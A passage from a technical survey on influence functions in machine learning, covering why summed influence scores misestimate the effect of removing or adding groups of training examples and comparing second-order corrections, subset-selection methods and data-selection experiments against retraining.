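The number *c* is the share of the model's curvature that one copy supplies in the direction in which it moves the parameters. In the mean example, where the formula is exact, *c* is 0.01, so the true effect is 1.1 times the estimate for 10 copies, twice for 50 and 10 times for 90. The correction grows sharply as the group approaches all of the data that determines a parameter.

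### Retraining without 1,700 groups

Koh and colleagues trained logistic regression models on five datasets with 1,800 to 55,000 examples. The tasks were predicting hospital readmissions, detecting spam, telling dogs from fish, recognizing handwritten digits, and deciding whether a sentence describes a chemical as causing a disease. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups (slightly fewer for the digits), each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They then retrained the model once without each group.

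They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing groups whose members were likely to act together. There were seven kinds of groups:

- examples with similar values of one feature
- examples from a cluster based on all the features
- examples from a cluster based on their gradients
- random examples from one class
- random examples from the whole dataset
- examples with large positive influence on the loss of a chosen test example
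- examples with large negative influence on that loss

The estimated and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 for test predictions, test losses and self-losses. The estimates usually had the right sign but were too small, except for groups with negative influence on test loss, meaning those whose removal should lower the loss. Stronger regularization made the estimates more accurate.

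These correlations are impressive, but the experiment's design probably raised them. The largest groups were 100 times the size of the smallest, and 1,200 of the 1,700 groups were chosen for their extreme influence on one of six test examples. Groups are easier to rank when their effects differ widely. The models were also all linear classifiers, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the results would hold for neural networks.

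They then studied two datasets with natural groups. In the chemical and disease dataset, 28 simple rules supplied the training labels, and each group was the set of examples that one rule had labeled. The estimated and actual effects of removing each group on test loss had a rank correlation of 1. Rules that labeled more examples had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. This is partly because each rule gave only positive or only negative labels, so removing a large group changed the balance between the classes.

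The other dataset, MultiNLI, contains 392,702 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. Each group consisted of the examples written by one of 380 crowdworkers. The rank correlation was 0.77 to 0.86, and workers who wrote more examples did not reliably have more influence. Koh and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the most prolific worker, who wrote 35,000 examples. In the main text, they report that retraining without these examples made the model worse, but in the appendix they describe the examples as lowering performance on many genres. The model was also weak, with 50.4% accuracy on a task with three possible answers.

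### The Newton step and the two parts of the error

Dividing by 80 instead of 100 in the mean example is a case of the *one-step Newton approximation*. It uses the Hessian of the examples that remain:

$$\Delta=(H-H_W)^{-1}\sum_{i\in W}g_i ,$$

where *H_W* is the part of the Hessian that comes from the group. For squared error, this is the exact change in the parameters. For logistic regression it is approximate, because the curvature also changes as the parameters move. On the four datasets where Koh and colleagues tested it, the Newton estimate was close to the result of retraining, with larger errors on hospital readmissions. Most of the error in influence functions must therefore lie in the difference between the two estimates.

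That difference has two main parts:

$$\underbrace{\nabla f^\top\bigl[(H-H_W)^{-1}-H^{-1}\bigr]\sum_{i\in W}g_i}_{\text{response of the parameters}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\nabla^2\!f\,\Delta}_{\text{curvature of the target}} ,$$

plus terms of third order and above in *f*. The first part arises because the remaining examples hold the parameters in place less firmly than the full dataset did. The second arises because the target itself may not change in a straight line as the parameters move. Both parts contain interactions between examples.

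The mean example can show both parts if the target is the squared loss ½(*y* − θ)² on a test value *y*. The table gives the change in this loss after removing the 20 ones.

| | Test value *y* = 1 | Test value *y* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | +0.128 | −0.032 |
| Correction for the parameters' response | +0.032 | −0.008 |
| Correction for the target's curvature | +0.020 | +0.020 |
| True change in loss | +0.180 | −0.020 |

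For *y* = 1, the corrections have the same sign as the estimate, so influence underestimates the change. For *y* = 0, the curvature correction has the opposite sign and is larger than the other correction, so influence overestimates the change, which explains the exception in the experiments. The loss curves upward, so its curvature correction is never negative and can only reduce or leave unchanged a predicted fall in loss.

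Koh and colleagues suggest reducing the curvature error by using influence only to estimate the new parameters and then computing the loss at those parameters. In the table, this changes the estimate for *y* = 0 from −0.032 to −0.019, which is nearly right. For *y* = 1 it gives +0.141, well short of +0.180, because the estimated shift in the mean is still too small. The Newton step corrects that shift, but it requires a new inverse Hessian for each group, while influence functions reuse the same one.

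### When the sign or the ranking is wrong

The factor by which influence functions underestimate a group's effect can differ between groups, and even between directions within one group. If the factor were the same for every group, the underestimation would do little harm.

In the mean example, the estimates already fail to rank the two groups by the size of their effects. The estimated effect is +0.16 for removing the 80 zeros and −0.16 for removing the 20 ones, while the true effects are +0.80 and −0.20. The estimates are equal in size because, without a penalty, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero at the minimum. Any group and the rest of the data therefore have equal and opposite estimated effects, however many examples each contains.

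Influence can get the sign of a group's effect wrong only if the model has at least two parameters. Suppose a model estimates two means, each from 100 numbers, and we remove a group containing 90 of the first 100 numbers and 10 of the second. Suppose influence predicts that each mean will rise by 1. The true rise is the predicted rise times the original count divided by the remaining count, which is 100/10 = 10 for the first mean and 100/90 ≈ 1.11 for the second. If the target is the first mean minus twice the second, influence predicts a fall of 1, but the target actually rises by about 7.8.

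Koh and colleagues built counterexamples of both kinds for logistic regression, using the Newton approximation in place of retraining. To show that influence can get the sign wrong, they drew 120 points in 60 dimensions and selected the 120 pairs of points for which influence and the Newton step moved the parameters in the most different directions. For a suitably chosen test point, the two estimates were nearly uncorrelated and sometimes had opposite signs. To show that influence can rank groups wrongly, they used a dataset with many copies of each of four distinct points. Influence always underestimated the effect of removing copies of a single point, but the size of the underestimate varied so much between groups that a group with low influence could have a large effect.

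Their theory doesn't explain why the effects measured on real data followed a narrow curve. For the self-loss, they proved that the Newton estimate lies between 1 and 1 + 3*s*/2 + *s*²/2 times the influence, ignoring third-order terms, where *s* is the largest curvature of the training loss divided by λ. If *s* is 100, the upper limit is 5,151 times the influence, which allows far more variation than they measured.

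One possible explanation is that curvature in these datasets is spread fairly evenly over many examples. The correction factor would then depend mostly on a group's size, as it does for a mean, where all groups of the same size have the same factor. Influence would rank groups of equal size correctly. It would underestimate the effects of larger groups more, but those groups tend to have larger estimates anyway.

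*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) explains why the Newton step is so much more accurate. Earlier error bounds required the loss to curve upward by some minimum amount everywhere, which often only the penalty can guarantee. With a typical penalty, these bounds grow with the size of the dataset even though the real error shrinks. The 2025 analysis requires this curvature only near the Newton step.

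For logistic regression with normally distributed features, they calculated how the errors in the parameters grow when *k* random examples are removed from *n* examples with *d* features. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the results are

$$\text{Newton error}\sim\frac{kd}{n^2},\qquad \text{gap between Newton and influence}\sim\frac{k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{n^2} .$$

With 100 features per removed example, the gap is about 10 times the Newton error, so nearly all of the influence error is avoidable. The proof assumes that *k* and *d* are both much smaller than √*n*. When the number of parameters is close to or above the number of examples, influence functions still tend to underestimate the effect of removals, even in logistic regression, according to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025).

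### Adding examples reverses the error

Adding a group increases the curvature, so the factor for *m* copies becomes 1/(1 + *mc*). If we add 20 more ones to the original 100 numbers, influence predicts that the mean will rise by 0.16. It actually rises by 0.133, from 20/100 to 40/120. With *c* = 0.01, adding 50 copies has 67% of the predicted effect, and adding 90 has 53%. Koh and colleagues note that influence, which underestimates the effect of removing a group, overestimates the effect of adding one.

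Near-duplicates make both errors worse. Removing one of two near-duplicates may change little because the other still supplies the same information, but removing both can change a lot. As with the OR gate, the sum of the separate effects is then too small. When two near-duplicates are added to a dataset that has nothing like them, either one alone would supply most of the new information, so adding their scores counts the same benefit twice.

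The curvature of the target also contributes to this reversal. Heo and colleagues write the effect of removal as a linear term plus a quadratic term. For addition, the linear term changes sign but the quadratic term doesn't. If the linear term for removing a group is a 0.10 increase in test loss and the quadratic term is 0.03, removing the group raises the loss by 0.13, but adding another copy lowers it by only 0.07. The quadratic term grows with the square of the number of near-duplicates, so ten of them have 10 times the linear term of one but 100 times its quadratic term. This matters when selecting training data for language models, because the highest-scoring examples are often similar to one another.

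### Choosing the most influential subset

A high correlation across many groups doesn't guarantee that influence functions will find the group with the largest effect. Economists, for example, may want to know whether dropping a few households from a study would reverse its conclusion. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) calculate in *Finding Most Influential Sets* that checking every set of 10 examples out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. The search is easy if scores are additive. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* points out that one can then take the highest-scoring examples and reuse the same scores for sets of any size.

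Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that even in linear regression, this method can fail to find the single most influential example. It can fail because the exact effect of removing example *i* is its estimated influence divided by 1 − *hᵢ*. The *leverage* *hᵢ* measures how strongly the example pulls the fitted line toward itself, and it plays the same role as *c* above. Influence functions underestimate this effect most for high-leverage examples, which are often outliers.

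Using exact single effects corrects this, but sets of two or more can still be wrong. For *m* identical examples with leverage *h*, Hu and colleagues showed that

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all }m}{\text{effect of removing one}}=\frac{m(1-h)}{1-mh} .$$

The ratio always exceeds *m*, and it grows without limit as *h* approaches 1/*m*. Suppose a dataset contains two pairs of duplicates, and the pairs don't interact.

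| | Leverage of each example | Influence of each | Exact effect of removing one | Sum for the pair | True effect of removing the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.40 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Pair B | 0.05 | 1.9 | 2 | 4 | 4.2 |

Both kinds of score select pair B, although removing pair A has the larger effect. Hu and colleagues call this *amplification*. They also describe *cancellation*, in which two examples have the largest individual effects, but after one is removed, removing the other moves the prediction back.

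An adaptive greedy method removes the example with the largest effect, refits the model, recalculates all the scores and repeats. Hu and colleagues proved that it handles cancellation correctly for sets of two if the best set contains the most influential single example. In tests on a regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network, the method found sets with larger average effects than one-pass ranking did at every size tested. But it can't undo a bad first choice. In the table, it would remove one member of pair B and then the other.

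Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, tested whether these methods could find a set of examples, at most about 1% of the data, whose removal reverses the sign of a regression coefficient. They checked each method's selection by refitting the regression without those examples.

| Data | Removals that reverse the sign | Coefficient before and after | Sum of influences | Sum of exact single effects | Greedy removal |
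|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, one outlier | 1 of 1,001 | about 1 → about −1 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Simulated, two populations | 10 of 1,010 | 0.52 → −0.99 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Gene activity in mouse cells | 172 of 65,539 | 0.536 → −0.003 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| House prices and pool area | 3 of 340 | 207.78 → −6.66 | fails | fails | succeeds |

In the outlier case, 1,000 points follow a falling line and one lies at (1,000,000, 1,000,000). This point pulls the fitted line so close to itself that its prediction error and estimated influence are both almost zero. In the mouse data, the additive methods didn't reverse the sign even when they could remove up to 656 cells, although removing 172 well-chosen cells was enough.

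Huang and colleagues also proved that as two outliers move far away together, the exact effect of removing either one alone approaches zero, while the effect of removing both generally does not.

These examples are meant to expose failures, but Huang and colleagues also found real datasets on which every method succeeded. They reduced the housing data so that three houses made up about 1% of it. The additive methods failed mainly when a few points had extreme leverage, which a simple plot would show. The additive methods are also much faster. With 75,000 examples and 50 variables, ranking by influence took 0.03 seconds, while greedy removal with exact single effects took 76 seconds.

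For a single regression coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig found a way to get the exact answer quickly. Let *xᵢ* be the variable of interest, after subtracting what the other variables predict, and *rᵢ* the prediction error. Removing the set *S* lowers the coefficient by exactly

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_ir_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2} .$$

In the mean example, every *xᵢ* is 1 and this is 16/80 = 0.20. The numerator and denominator are each simple sums, so all the interactions come from dividing one by the other. To find the best set of *k* examples:

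1. Rank the examples by *xᵢrᵢ*, which is the same order as ranking them by influence, and take the top *k*.
2. Compute the exact effect of removing this set, and call it η.
3. Rank the examples again by *xᵢrᵢ* + η*xᵢ*², which gives extra credit for removing curvature, and take the top *k*.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the set stops changing.

Konrad and Kuschnig proved that this always finds the best set. It typically took three rounds, and with a million examples it found the best set of 100,000 in less than 0.2 seconds. They used it to check greedy removal on seven trials of small loans to poor households. Greedy removal usually came close to the largest possible effect, though often with a different set of examples. In one direction of the Mongolian trial, however, its results stayed worse than the best possible after an early choice. The exact method depends on the formula above,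 so models such as neural networks would still need an approximation.

Hu and colleagues' results also raise doubts about the linear datamodeling score, the benchmark based on retraining with random subsets of the data. They ask whether a high score means a method is better or only that it fits the additive assumption. Random subsets may also be an easy test. Koh and colleagues expected random removals to leave the parameters close to their original values, so they built most of their groups from examples likely to act together.

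## Second-order group influence: three ways to correct the sum

Summed influence scores misestimate the effect of removing a group of training examples, partly because the parameters respond nonlinearly to the removal and partly because the target function is nonlinear in the parameters. Most corrections proposed since 2019 fix only one of these errors.

### Expanding the parameters' response

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, approximated, to second order, how removing a group changes the parameters. They also changed the path by which the group is removed. In the usual derivation, the weights of the group's members fall from 1 to 0 while all other weights stay at 1. They raise the other weights at the same time to keep the total weight constant. If the group is a fraction *p* of the data, each remaining example ends with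 a weight of 1/(1 − *p*). Multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum, so without a separate penalty on the parameters, both paths end at the same retrained model.

The new path starts faster. At the minimum all the gradients add up to zero, so raising the weights of the remaining examples pushes the parameters in the same direction as lowering the weights of the group. Expanding to second order and ignoring third derivatives of the loss gives the shift

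$$\Delta\approx\frac{1}{1-p}\Bigl[I+\frac{1}{1-p}\bigl(H^{-1}H_W-pI\bigr)\Bigr]H^{-1}\sum_{i\in W}g_i .$$

As before, *H* is the Hessian of the training objective, *H_W* is the group's part of it, and *H*⁻¹Σ*gᵢ* is the ordinary influence estimate. *I* is the identity matrix. The inner brackets compare the group's share of the curvature with its share of the examples. (Basu and colleagues state the theorem for raising the group's weight. For removal, the first-order term changes sign and the second-order term doesn't.)

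In the example of the mean, where influence predicts −0.16 and the truth is −0.20, the factor 1/(1 − *p*) corrects the whole error, because −0.16/0.8 = −0.20. The inner brackets are zero because the 20 ones supply 20% of the curvature, the same as their share of the data. The total weight stays at 100 along the new path, so the mean changes linearly.

The formula is only approximate when the group's share of the curvature differs from its share of the examples, *p*. With squared error, if the group supplies a fraction *s* of the curvature in some direction, the true shift in that direction is 1/(1 − *s*) times the influence estimate. The formula replaces this curve with its tangent at *s* = *p*. For a group with 20% of the examples and 50% of the curvature, the true shift is twice the influence estimate, but the formula gives 1.72 times. If the same group has 90% of the curvature, the true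 shift is 10 times the estimate, and the formula gives 2.34 times.

Basu and colleagues tested the estimate on logistic regression, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and 10,000 synthetic points. They removed groups of 1.6% to 60% of the training data, retrained, and mostly measured the effect on a test example that the model had misclassified. For random groups on MNIST, the second-order estimate improved the correlation with retraining only slightly when the groups were small, but almost always by more than 40% when they contained over 36% of the data. For groups drawn from a single class, the gain was at least 15% at every size. The factor 1/(1 − *p*) multiplies the scores of equal-sized groups by the same number, so any gains among those groups must come from the comparison of curvature.

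For a neural network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, both the first-order and second-order estimates were too small at every group size, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. The second-order estimate was only marginally better.

The second-order term multiplies the curvature of one example by the gradient of the other for every pair, so the examples with the highest individual scores may no longer form the highest-scoring group. Basu and colleagues searched for influential groups by solving a relaxed quadratic optimization problem. On 20,000 synthetic points, this found groups with larger effects than ranking by influence did. However, they measured those effects with the same second-order estimate that the search maximized, so the result is weak evidence that retraining would also show larger effects.

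### Rescaling each example's score

The 2020 estimate requires a new calculation for every group. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins kept the convenience of a sum by correcting each example's score once. They calculate the Newton step for removing each example alone and add up the results:

$$\Delta\approx\sum_{i\in W}(H-H_i)^{-1}g_i=\sum_{i\in W}\frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i}.$$

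The second form holds for models such as logistic regression, where *hᵢ* is the example's leverage. In the mean example every leverage is 0.01, so the estimate changes only from −0.160 to −0.162. The correction matters more in models with many parameters. Without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. A model with half as many parameters as examples therefore has an average leverage of 0.5, and the correction doubles a typical score.

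Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the estimates with the results of retraining after removing 0.1% to 5% of the examples, on five tasks involving images, spam and sounds. Rescaled influence was usually close to the actual effect and to the full Newton step, and much more accurate than ordinary influence. On pictures of cats and dogs, ordinary influence ranked the groups incorrectly because groups chosen in different ways had different correction factors. They suggest that ordinary influence ranks groups well, as Koh and colleagues found, when most examples have similar factors. Rescaled influence was less accurate on the sound dataset and on small samples of movie reviews.

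A group's corrected score is still the sum of its members' scores, so it can't capture how near-duplicates interact. In linear regression, the members' scores are the exact effects of removing each example alone, and relying on those effects meant choosing the wrong pair of duplicates in the earlier comparison of pairs A and B. This weakness also shows in the error bound for rescaled influence, which covers groups of at most 1/(2δ*C*) examples, where δ is the largest overlap in curvature between two examples and *C* is 1/(1 − *h*) for the largest leverage *h*. For two identical examples with a leverage of 0.40, as in pair A, the limit is 0.75, so the bound covers no group.

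Large random groups cause a different problem, which the mean example also shows. Each example supplies very little curvature, but 20 together supply a fifth of the total. In their later paper on the Newton step, Rubinstein and Hopkins multiply the rescaled sum by *n*/(*n* − *k*), where *k* is the number of examples removed. This is the factor 1/(1 − *p*) again, and it changes −0.162 to −0.202. For logistic regression with normally distributed features, they proved that this extra factor makes the sum about as accurate as the Newton step for random groups. The factor matters mainly when *k* exceeds the number of features. For groups chosen to make the error as large as possible, the original rescaling has the same guarantee without it.

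They checked this on 65,536 synthetic examples with 512 features and on movie reviews. The doubly rescaled sum and the Newton step were much closer to the results of retraining than the other two estimates, especially when many examples were removed. They removed examples only at random, so the test couldn't reveal errors from groups of near-duplicates.

### Expanding the target function

Heo and colleagues leave the parameters' response at first order and expand the target function *f* instead. Let *uᵢ* = *H*⁻¹*gᵢ* be the shift that influence functions predict for removing example *i*, and let *u_W* be the sum of these shifts over the group. A Taylor expansion of the target gives

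$$f(\hat\theta+u_W)-f(\hat\theta)\approx\nabla f^\top u_W+\tfrac12\,u_W^\top H_f\,u_W ,$$

where *H_f* is the Hessian of the target with respect to the parameters. Multiplying out the second term separates the examples from the pairs:

$$\tfrac12\,u_W^\top H_f\,u_W=\tfrac12\sum_{a\in W}u_a^\top H_f\,u_a+\sum_{a<b}u_a^\top H_f\,u_b .$$

The terms with a single example are own-curvature terms, and those with two are cross terms. Heo and colleagues call the whole expression an interaction term, although only the cross terms describe interactions.

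The mean is linear in θ, so if it is the target, *H_f* is zero and the estimate stays at −0.16. The correction does change the estimate if the target is the squared loss on a test value *y*. The table shows the estimated changes from removing the 20 ones.

| Estimate | The mean | Loss on *y* = 1 | Loss on *y* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | −0.160 | +0.128 | −0.032 |
| Rescaled influence | −0.162 | +0.129 | −0.032 |
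| Second-order response (2020) | −0.200 | +0.160 | −0.040 |
| Second-order target (2026) | −0.160 | +0.141 | −0.019 |
| Second-order response and target | −0.200 | +0.180 | −0.020 |
| True change | −0.200 | +0.180 | −0.020 |

Correcting only the parameters' response makes the estimate for *y* = 0 worse, because the two errors partly cancel there.

The second-order target estimates match those from Koh and colleagues' suggestion of computing the loss at the estimated new parameters. The two methods are identical whenever the target is quadratic. For other targets, evaluating *f* directly would avoid the Taylor expansion's error, but the expansion splits the correction into pairs, which makes it possible to explain the interactions and to choose groups quickly.

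### When two examples overlap and when they oppose each other

For binary logistic regression, the gradient of example *i* is (σᵢ − *yᵢ*)*xᵢ*, where σᵢ is the predicted probability of class 1 and *yᵢ* is the label, 0 or 1. Substituting this into the cross term gives

$$u_a^\top H_f\,u_b=(\sigma_a-y_a)(\sigma_b-y_b)\;x_a^\top H^{-1}H_fH^{-1}x_b .$$

The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are, and it is positive for similar inputs when the target is a loss that curves upward. The labels then determine the sign. Suppose the model gives two similar examples a probability of 0.6 each. If both have label 1, the product of the first two factors is (−0.4)(−0.4) = +0.16. If one has label 1 and the other has label 0, the product is (−0.4)(0.6) = −0.24.

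A positive cross term raises the estimated loss whether the examples are added or removed, so similar examples with the same label behave like the near-duplicates described earlier. Similar examples with different labels interact in the opposite way. Heo and colleagues connect this to the idea that such examples help a classifier locate the boundary between classes.

However, a negative cross term doesn't prove that a pair is useful. The term compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, and examples with opposite labels may cancel each other's effect on the parameters. A mislabeled copy of a training example would also have a negative cross term with the original.

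The formula extends to deep networks if the gradients of the network's outputs replace the inputs. Suppose a ten-class model gives 90% probability to each example's correct class and divides the rest equally. If two examples have the same output gradients, the factor that depends on labels is nine times as large when their labels match as when they differ, and has the opposite sign. Overlap within a class can therefore be much stronger than the opposite interaction between any two classes. Heo and colleagues averaged the cross terms for every pair of classes in three image classifiers. The averages were highest for images of the same class and lowest for classes that look alike.

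### Comparing the estimates with retraining

To test the estimates, Heo and colleagues built groups of similar examples by choosing a training example at random and adding the ones for which the model gave the most similar outputs. Most groups had 400 members, and there were 50 for each of six combinations of dataset and model:

- logistic regression on MNIST
- a small network on MNIST
- a small network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images
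- a small network that predicts the strength of concrete
- a small network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's symptoms
- ResNet-9, an image classifier, on the photographs in CIFAR-10

They retrained each model without each group and compared the rankings of estimated and actual changes in test loss. The second-order target estimate had the highest rank correlation in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than that of ordinary influence, whose correlation was close to zero in the hardest cases. They selected groups of similar examples, where cross terms should be largest, so the gain may be smaller for ordinary groups.

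Adding the 2020 correction to the second-order target estimate either changed the correlation little or lowered it substantially, even though combining the two corrections is exact in the mean example. Heo and colleagues explain that a neural network's trained parameters may not change smoothly with the weights of the training examples, whereas the test loss does change smoothly with the parameters. This is plausible but incomplete, since their estimate still uses the first derivative of the trained parameters with respect to those weights. The second derivative may be much harder to estimate reliably.

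### Choosing instruction data

When adding data, the greedy method of Heo and colleagues starts with an empty selection *S* and repeatedly adds the candidate *i* with the lowest score,

$$-\nabla f^\top u_i+u_S^\top H_f\,u_i+\tfrac12\,u_i^\top H_f\,u_i .$$

The first term rewards candidates that would lower the loss on their own. The second penalizes overlap with the examples already selected, whose shifts add up to *u_S*. The third depends only on the candidate. The method computes *H_f uᵢ* once for each candidate and keeps a running total for the selection, so each new score requires only a few inner products.

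In a small test, each method selected examples from pools of 5,000 images, and a network was trained on each selection. Ranking by ordinary influence produced worse classifiers than random selection. When it selected few examples, they came from only a few classes, so the network had little or no training data for the others. The greedy method chose about as varied a mix of classes as random selection and gave the lowest test loss on both MNIST and FashionMNIST.

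For each of seven tasks, they then selected 13,534 examples, or 5%, from a pool of about 270,000 instructions and answers, and fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B on them. They repeated the training with five random seeds. The last column below gives the best result among three other methods. LESS compares gradients, while RDS+ and NV-Embed compare representations of the texts.

| Task | Random | Additive influence | Greedy with interactions | Best of the other three |
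|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.75 | 19.35 | 52.69 | 58.44 (RDS+) |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.65 | 20.63 | 30.94 | 24.65 (RDS+) |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.03 | 88.72 | 90.44 | 90.11 (LESS) |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 56.46 | 48.66 | 63.43 | 62.11 (LESS) |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.50 | 77.38 | 79.39 | 77.40 (LESS) |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.85 | 69.52 | 71.17 | 71.75 (NV-Embed) |
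| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 75.76 | 76.92 | 79.87 | 76.73 (LESS) |
| Average | 63.00 | 57.31 | 66.85 | 61.82 (NV-Embed) |

The greedy method beat random selection on every task and had the best result on five. On GSM8K, both methods that compare texts beat it. Heo and colleagues suggest that the problems in GSM8K are so alike that finding similar texts works unusually well. On ECQA, NV-Embed beat the greedy method by 0.58 points and LESS beat it by 0.02.

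The comparison with additive influence is the most informative because both methods use the same gradients and starting model and differ only in the second-order terms. Those terms raised the average by 9.5 points. Half of that gain came from GSM8K, where additive influence did extremely badly. Heo and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the cross terms and the own-curvature terms. The cross terms probably matter more, since the overlap penalty can grow with every example selected.

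The second-order terms added only about 50 seconds of computation per task. Additive influence and the greedy method each took about 31 GPU-hours, compared with 315 for LESS.

These results show that the penalty is useful for selecting data, but they don't show that the estimated effects were accurate. The formula predicts the effect of adding the new examples to the 13,534 randomly chosen examples used to train the starting model. The results instead come from fine-tuning the original Llama model on the selected examples alone. The greedy procedure also isn't guaranteed to find the best selection.

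### Groups whose members oppose each other

A group's summed score can be near zero either because every member has a small effect or because large effects cancel. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, describe this loss of information geometrically. For each member of a group of *m* examples, they use influence functions to estimate where the parameters would move if the whole group consisted of *m* copies of that member. The average of these *m* points is exactly the ordinary influence estimate for the group, so the sum discards how widely the points are spread around it.

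They measure the spread with *Bregman information*, the average divergence of the points from their center. A Bregman divergence is the gap between a convex function and its tangent line, and for a quadratic function it is half a squared distance. For a particular target, the measure reduces to half the variance of the members' influence scores. Scores of +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 have the same sum as four zeros, but their Bregman information is 0.005 rather than 0.

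When Choi and colleagues removed random groups containing 1% of the data, groups with more spread tended to have larger errors. The median rank correlation between spread and squared error was 0.87 for a logistic regression that distinguishes dogs from fish, 0.70 for a network on MNIST and 0.53 for a ResNet-9. For groups containing half the data, all three correlations were below 0.15, so spread predicts error poorly for very large groups. Spread can also be zero when the influence estimate is wrong. The 20 ones in the mean example are identical, but the estimate for them is off by a fifth.

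To correct the estimate, Choi and colleagues divide the group into *k* clusters of examples with similar gradients. Let Δ₁, …, Δₖ be the shifts that influence functions predict for removing each cluster. Their plain sum is the ordinary estimate again. The new method, Joint E2, gives each cluster a weight α and solves *k* equations for the weights:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{k}\Delta_r^\top(H-H_W)\,\Delta_s\,\alpha_s=\Delta_r^\top\sum_{i\in W}g_i ,\qquad r=1,\dots,k .$$

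This is a Newton step restricted to the *k* cluster directions, so it corrects the parameters' response but still approximates the target as linear. In the mean example, one cluster gets a weight of 1.25, which changes the estimate from −0.16 to −0.20.

The benefit of several clusters is clearer in the earlier example with two means, each from 100 numbers. The group contains 90 of the first 100 numbers and 10 of the second 100, and the target is the first mean minus twice the second.

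| Estimate | Rise in first mean | Rise in second mean | Change in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rescaled influence | 1.01 | 1.01 | −1.01 |
| Doubly rescaled influence | 2.02 | 2.02 | −2.02 |
| Second-order response (2020) | 3.6 | 0.4 | +2.8 |
| Second-order target (2026) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Joint E2, one cluster | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Joint E2, one cluster per mean | 10 | 1.11 | +7.8 |
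| Retraining | 10 | 1.11 | +7.8 |

A single factor can't correct the sign, because the two means need different factors. The 2020 formula gets the sign right but underestimates both rises. Two clusters give the exact answer because this example has only two parameters, so the clusters cover every direction in which the model can move. In a large network, a few clusters cover very little of the parameter space.

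### A reference that is not retraining

Choi and colleagues tested their method on 100 random groups for each model. The table shows the median *R*² over the test examples, where 1 means the estimates match the reference exactly. The last column shows results without the restriction to cluster directions.

| Model and share removed | Influence functions | One cluster | Two clusters | All directions |
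|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and fish, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| MNIST network, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-9, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | – |

On the two neural networks, most of the improvement came from rescaling the whole estimate, and the second cluster added little. Ordinary influence already ranked the groups almost perfectly, with median rank correlations of at least 0.98, so the corrections mainly made the size of the estimates more accurate.

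The clusters can be very uneven. One group of 6,000 MNIST images split into clusters of 5,997 and 3, and the two had opposite effects on several classes. Across all 100 MNIST groups, leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution lowered the median *R*² from 0.995 to 0.636. A few unusual examples can evidently account for much of the difference between random groups.

The reference for these scores was the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF), not a retrained model. The PBRF starts from the trained parameters θ̂ and finds the θ that minimizes

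$$\frac1n\sum_{v=1}^{n}D_v(\theta,\hat\theta)-\frac1n\sum_{i\in W}\ell_i(\theta)+\frac\lambda2\,\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2 .$$

The first term uses a Bregman divergence to penalize changes in the model's output on each training example *v*. The second subtracts the losses of the group, and the third keeps the parameters near their original values. The result is the model's local response to removing the group, including the nonlinear effects that influence functions omit. In the mean example with λ = 0, it is −0.20, the same value that retraining gives.

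For a neural network, the PBRF can differ greatly from the result of retraining. Retraining from scratch can lead to a different solution for reasons unrelated to the missing examples, such as the random starting point. Choi and colleagues follow Bae and colleagues (2022), who found that influence estimates for neural networks match the PBRF more closely than they match retraining. The PBRF is therefore a fair test of whether a correction improves the local approximation, but not of whether that approximation predicts the result of retraining without the data.

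This makes the scores of Choi and colleagues hard to compare with retraining results. Ordinary influence has an *R*² of 0.891 for ResNet-9 when the PBRF is the reference, while Basu and colleagues found no significant correlation with retraining for a much simpler network. The models and groups also differ between these experiments, so we can't tell from them how much of the failure on neural networks comes from the straight-line estimate and how much from the gap between a local response and a new training run.

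## Finding interactions by masking: one method on words, attention heads and training images

Gradients describe a model near one point or along one path, and most of the corrections above still produce one number per unit. The alternative is to switch off many random subsets of units, record the output each time, and fit a function with interaction terms to the results. The units can be words, attention heads or training examples, because the method needs only a record of which units were on and the resulting output. Kramár and colleagues also patched random subsets to bound what AtP* had missed, but they assumed that the effects were additive.

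### The Fourier expansion

Let *sᵢ* be +1 if unit *i* is present and −1 if it is masked. We can write any function of *n* such units exactly as a weighted sum of products of signs:

$$f(s)=\sum_{T}F(T)\prod_{i\in T}s_i,\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{s}f(s)\prod_{i\in T}s_i .$$

The sum includes every group *T* of units, including the empty group, whose coefficient is the average output. This is the Fourier expansion of *f*, and a term's order is the number of units in its group.

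The functions *x₁* + 2*x₂x₃* and *x₁* + *x₂* + *x₃* have identical Shapley values. Substituting *xᵢ* = (1 + *sᵢ*)/2 gives

$$x_1+2x_2x_3=1+\tfrac12s_1+\tfrac12s_2+\tfrac12s_3+\tfrac12s_2s_3,$$

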